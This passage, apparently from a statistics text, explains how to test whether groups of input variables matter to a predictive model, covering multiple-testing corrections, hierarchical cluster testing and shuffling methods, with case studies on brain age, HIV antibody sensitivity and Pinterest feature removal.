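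The analyst can also try to predict the whole group from the inputs outside it. If the prediction is almost perfect, those inputs nearly duplicate the group, and the analyst should consider enlarging it. Neither this check nor a comparison of the inputs' distributions uses the outcome.

### Correcting for many tests

If 16 groups are all irrelevant and their tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level is 56%. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, which gives 0.0031 here. The chance of any false positive is then at most 5%, even if the tests depend on each other or the groups overlap.

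Holm's method gives the same guarantee and never rejects fewer groups. The analyst compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/16, the next with 0.05/15, and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold. An analyst who can tolerate a known share of false discoveries can use the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure or knockoffs instead.

The correction has to cover every group tested, not only those in the final report. Testing the diffusion variables both by measure and by region takes 57 tests.

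### From large groups to smaller ones

A significant result for a group does not show which of its markers matter, whether higher values go with a higher or lower risk, or whether changing any marker would change the outcome. Follow-up tests of each marker separately may give no significant results if the markers are strongly correlated.

Nicolai Meinshausen published a procedure in 2008 that searches for the smallest groups the data can support. It uses a tree of clusters like the one above:

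1. Test all the variables together at the 5% level.
2. If the result is significant, test each of the two clusters below it. A cluster with $|C|$ of the $m$ variables has to reach the level $0.05 \times |C|/m$.
3. Continue below every significant cluster and stop below every other one.

For example, a study might measure 40 blood markers. The whole set is significant at 5%, and the tree splits it into 30 general markers and ten liver markers. The liver cluster needs a p-value of at most $0.05 \times 10/40 = 0.0125$, and its p-value is 0.004. It splits into clusters of six and four, which need p-values of at most 0.0075 and 0.005. If their p-values are 0.03 and 0.02, the search stops on that branch. The analyst reports that the liver markers matter as a group, without saying which ones.

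The chance of any false positive in the whole search is at most 5%. The search starts at the top of the tree, so a false positive can occur only if the test rejects the first irrelevant cluster on some path down. These first irrelevant clusters cannot overlap, so their sizes add up to at most $m$ and their levels to at most 5%.

A single marker at the bottom of the tree must be significant at level 0.05/40, the same as under a Bonferroni correction for 40 single tests, but every cluster above it must also be significant. This added requirement can reduce power when one strong variable is grouped with many irrelevant ones, as in the table above.

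The procedure needs a valid p-value for each cluster, which a network test can supply. The full tree for 40 markers has 79 clusters. Refitting with five folds would require training up to 400 networks, although the search usually stops long before testing every cluster. Conditional shuffling would need five networks and up to 395 models of the groups.

### Brain scans and age in the UK Biobank

Chamma and colleagues tested the 16 UK Biobank groups with conditional shuffling, using a network with internal stacking, which reduces each group to a few weighted sums. They required a p-value below 0.001, which is stricter than the Bonferroni threshold. All but one of the brain groups were highly significant. Lifestyle and education were also among the top predictors, even with the brain data in the model.

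Nobody knows which groups are relevant, so the researchers checked how well the selected groups predicted the outcome. In each of ten folds, they selected the significant groups, retrained the network on only those groups, and tested it on the data left out. The reduced model had an R-squared of 0.8 and an average error of 2.9 years, not visibly worse than the full model. Networks trained directly on brain images have errors of 2 to 3 years.

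This check can reveal relevant groups that the test missed. For example, if two groups were near-copies of each other and the test had found neither significant, dropping both would have hurt the predictions. False positives would go undetected, because keeping an irrelevant group does little harm to the predictions.

There is reason to suspect some. The one non-significant brain group was mean diffusivity, the average rate at which water diffuses. Three other groups, L1, L2 and L3, hold the rates along three perpendicular directions, and mean diffusivity is by definition their average:

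$$MD = \frac{L1 + L2 + L3}{3}.$$

If all four groups contain averages over the same 48 regions, any one of them can be calculated from the other three. No group then adds information to the other three, so the conditional null hypothesis is true for each. A correct test should usually find none of them significant, but this one found every group significant except mean diffusivity.

Internal stacking is a likely cause. The forest had to predict the summary of L1 from the summaries of the other groups, but the formula holds for the original variables, not for weighted sums with different weights. The forest may also have been too inaccurate. Either way, these four groups should have been tested as one, which would have given a sensible null hypothesis and a more informative result.

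The education result shows why a significant group needs careful interpretation. Britain raised the school-leaving age in 1947 and again in 1972, so older participants probably had different schooling from younger ones. Education can therefore help predict age even if it has no connection to how the brain ages.

### Joint and conditional shuffling on the same brain data

In their earlier paper, Chamma and colleagues compared joint and conditional shuffling on the same 8,357 people, testing one variable at a time. They predicted age, cognition, mood, and habits such as sleep, exercise, smoking and drinking alcohol. The two methods disagreed most about age, where conditional shuffling rejected 16 of 66 brain inputs that joint shuffling had accepted.

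They attribute this to correlations between brain variables, which make joint shuffling produce false positives. The theory and the simulations support that explanation. But conditional shuffling has difficulty detecting a relevant variable that the others largely predict, so some of the 16 may be relevant variables that it missed. They say that the differences are hard to judge without knowing which variables matter. The mostly low correlations in this dataset would explain why the two methods agreed as often as they did.

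### An antibody against HIV

Williamson and colleagues used split refitting to examine 13 groups of input features in data on 611 HIV viruses. Their models used about 800 features of the virus's outer protein to predict whether a low concentration of the antibody VRC01 was enough to neutralise half of the virus in the laboratory. The models were weighted averages of lassos, random forests and boosted trees, and included no neural network.

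Five groups had p-values far below the Bonferroni level of $0.05/13 = 0.0038$ when they measured importance by AUC:

| Group of protein sites | p-value |
|---|---|
| Binding sites for CD4, the human protein HIV uses to enter cells | $7.0 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| Sites where VRC01 binds | $8.1 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| Sites with enough exposed surface | $1.7 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| Sites that vary together with the VRC01 binding sites | $4.7 \times 10^{-6}$ |
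| Sites that indicate attached sugars | $8.1 \times 10^{-6}$ |

Each p-value came from comparing a reduced model, which contained only the infected person's geographic region, with a full model that added a single group. The test therefore assessed whether that group predicts the outcome when only geography is known. It did not test the conditional null hypothesis, because it ignored the other 12 groups. One group consists of sites that vary together with another group, so it is unsurprising that several groups were significant.

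A supplementary analysis did compare each group with all the others. Only the VRC01 binding sites remained significant (p = 0.0006), and only when importance was measured by AUC, not accuracy. This analysis also used a different outcome, whether the virus resisted even the highest concentration tested, so the change from five significant groups to one is not due to the conditioning alone.

The 12 non-significant results are little evidence that those groups don't matter, because the test had low power. The full model had an AUC of 0.90 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.87 to 0.94, which implies a standard error of about 0.018. The standard error of the difference in AUC is twice that, about 0.036, because the two models were evaluated on separate halves of the viruses. Withholding a group would have to lower the AUC by almost 0.1 to be significant after the Bonferroni correction.

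Laboratory experiments partly support this ranking. They had already shown that changes at the CD4 binding sites alter a virus's sensitivity to VRC01, so the high rank of this group was expected. Williamson and colleagues suggest using the ranking to decide which groups to study first in the data from two prevention trials, but still recommend analysing all the groups.

### Brain regions in 45 patients

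The random-forest study by Wehenkel and colleagues had only 45 patients at risk of Alzheimer's disease. Its comparison with shuffled copies corrects for multiple tests, because an irrelevant region has to outrank the best of all the copies, not just its own, to appear relevant.

With so few patients, such a test can detect only strong associations. In an ordinary correlation test with 45 patients, a correlation must exceed 0.29 to be significant at the 5% level, and about 0.50 after a Bonferroni correction for 100 regions. So a region missing from the list may still matter.

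### Planting a variable that cannot matter

Researchers can check a test on real data by adding a variable they know is irrelevant, as Reyero Lobo and colleagues did with the breast cancer data. They built the variable from the real inputs plus independent noise, so it correlates with those inputs and usually with the outcome, but it adds no information about the outcome once those inputs are known. They repeated this with new random numbers and counted how often each test gave a significant result for the added variable. With less noise, the variable correlates more strongly with the real inputs, which makes the case harder.

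The Wilcoxon test with conditional shuffling passed this check at every correlation tried. The same experiment was repeated on datasets about wine, diabetes and Californian house prices, with between 442 and 20,640 observations each.

Planting a variable is only a partial remedy, because it does not reveal false positives among the real inputs. The planted variable also satisfies additive innovation, the assumption that conditional shuffling relies on, because it is built as a function of the other inputs plus independent noise. Real inputs may violate this assumption, so a tougher check would plant a yes/no variable, or one whose noise is larger for some patients than for others.

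An analyst could extend this idea to groups by adding noisy copies of all ten liver markers and testing the copies as a group. The copies are irrelevant given the real markers, but they are strongly correlated with a group that may matter.

The analyst should remove the planted variables before testing the real groups, because the model can use a noisy copy in place of the original, which lowers the original's importance. In a linear model, a copy that has a correlation of 0.9 with an otherwise independent input reduces that input's leave-out importance by 81%.

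### Removing many groups at once

Irrelevant inputs cost companies money to store and process. *FORTE* (Arun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest finds inputs it can remove from its recommendation models. The method shuffles a group of inputs in a trained network, as in joint shuffling, and records the relative change in AUC or a similar measure, but it does not compute p-values.

A first screen of one ranking model found 189 groups that could each be shuffled alone without lowering the AUC for predicting which images users would enlarge. Arun and colleagues then shuffled these groups cumulatively on 1.5 million examples, starting with the least important. Of the 176 steps that changed the AUC, 68 lowered it, though none should have if the groups acted independently.

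Shuffling the groups one at a time had raised the AUC by amounts that added up to 6.6%. Shuffling all 189 together raised it by only 3.1%. The gain peaked at 3.9% after 64 groups, so shuffling the remaining 125 lowered the AUC on balance. The order also mattered. Across 20 random orders, only 53 of the 176 groups with a positive score raised the AUC every time.

The choice of outcome and measure could reverse the conclusion. When the outcome was clicks, shuffling the same 189 groups together raised the AUC by 2.0% but lowered the area under the precision–recall curve by 3.8%. The latter measure gives more weight to rare positive cases.

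These numbers come from a fixed network run on shuffled data, and a retrained network could adapt to the missing inputs. Pinterest therefore retrains the model without the candidates and then tests it on real users. For a search model with 111 inputs, Arun and colleagues prepared three nested sets of 32, 48 and 59 inputs to remove. All three sets passed the shuffling and retraining checks. In the experiment with users, removing 59 inputs worsened one secondary measure, so Pinterest removed 48. It also removed eight inputs from the ranking model, cutting the number of trainable weights by 30%, after a three-week experiment found no significant harm.

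An experiment with users comes closer to a known answer than any reanalysis of old data, although a finding of "no significant harm" does not rule out a small loss. Few hospitals could run such an experiment for every group of blood markers. But they can avoid the mistake that the first screen would have caused, which is dropping several groups because each is non-significant on its own. Those groups may still matter together, so the analyst should combine them into one group and test it before dropping them.
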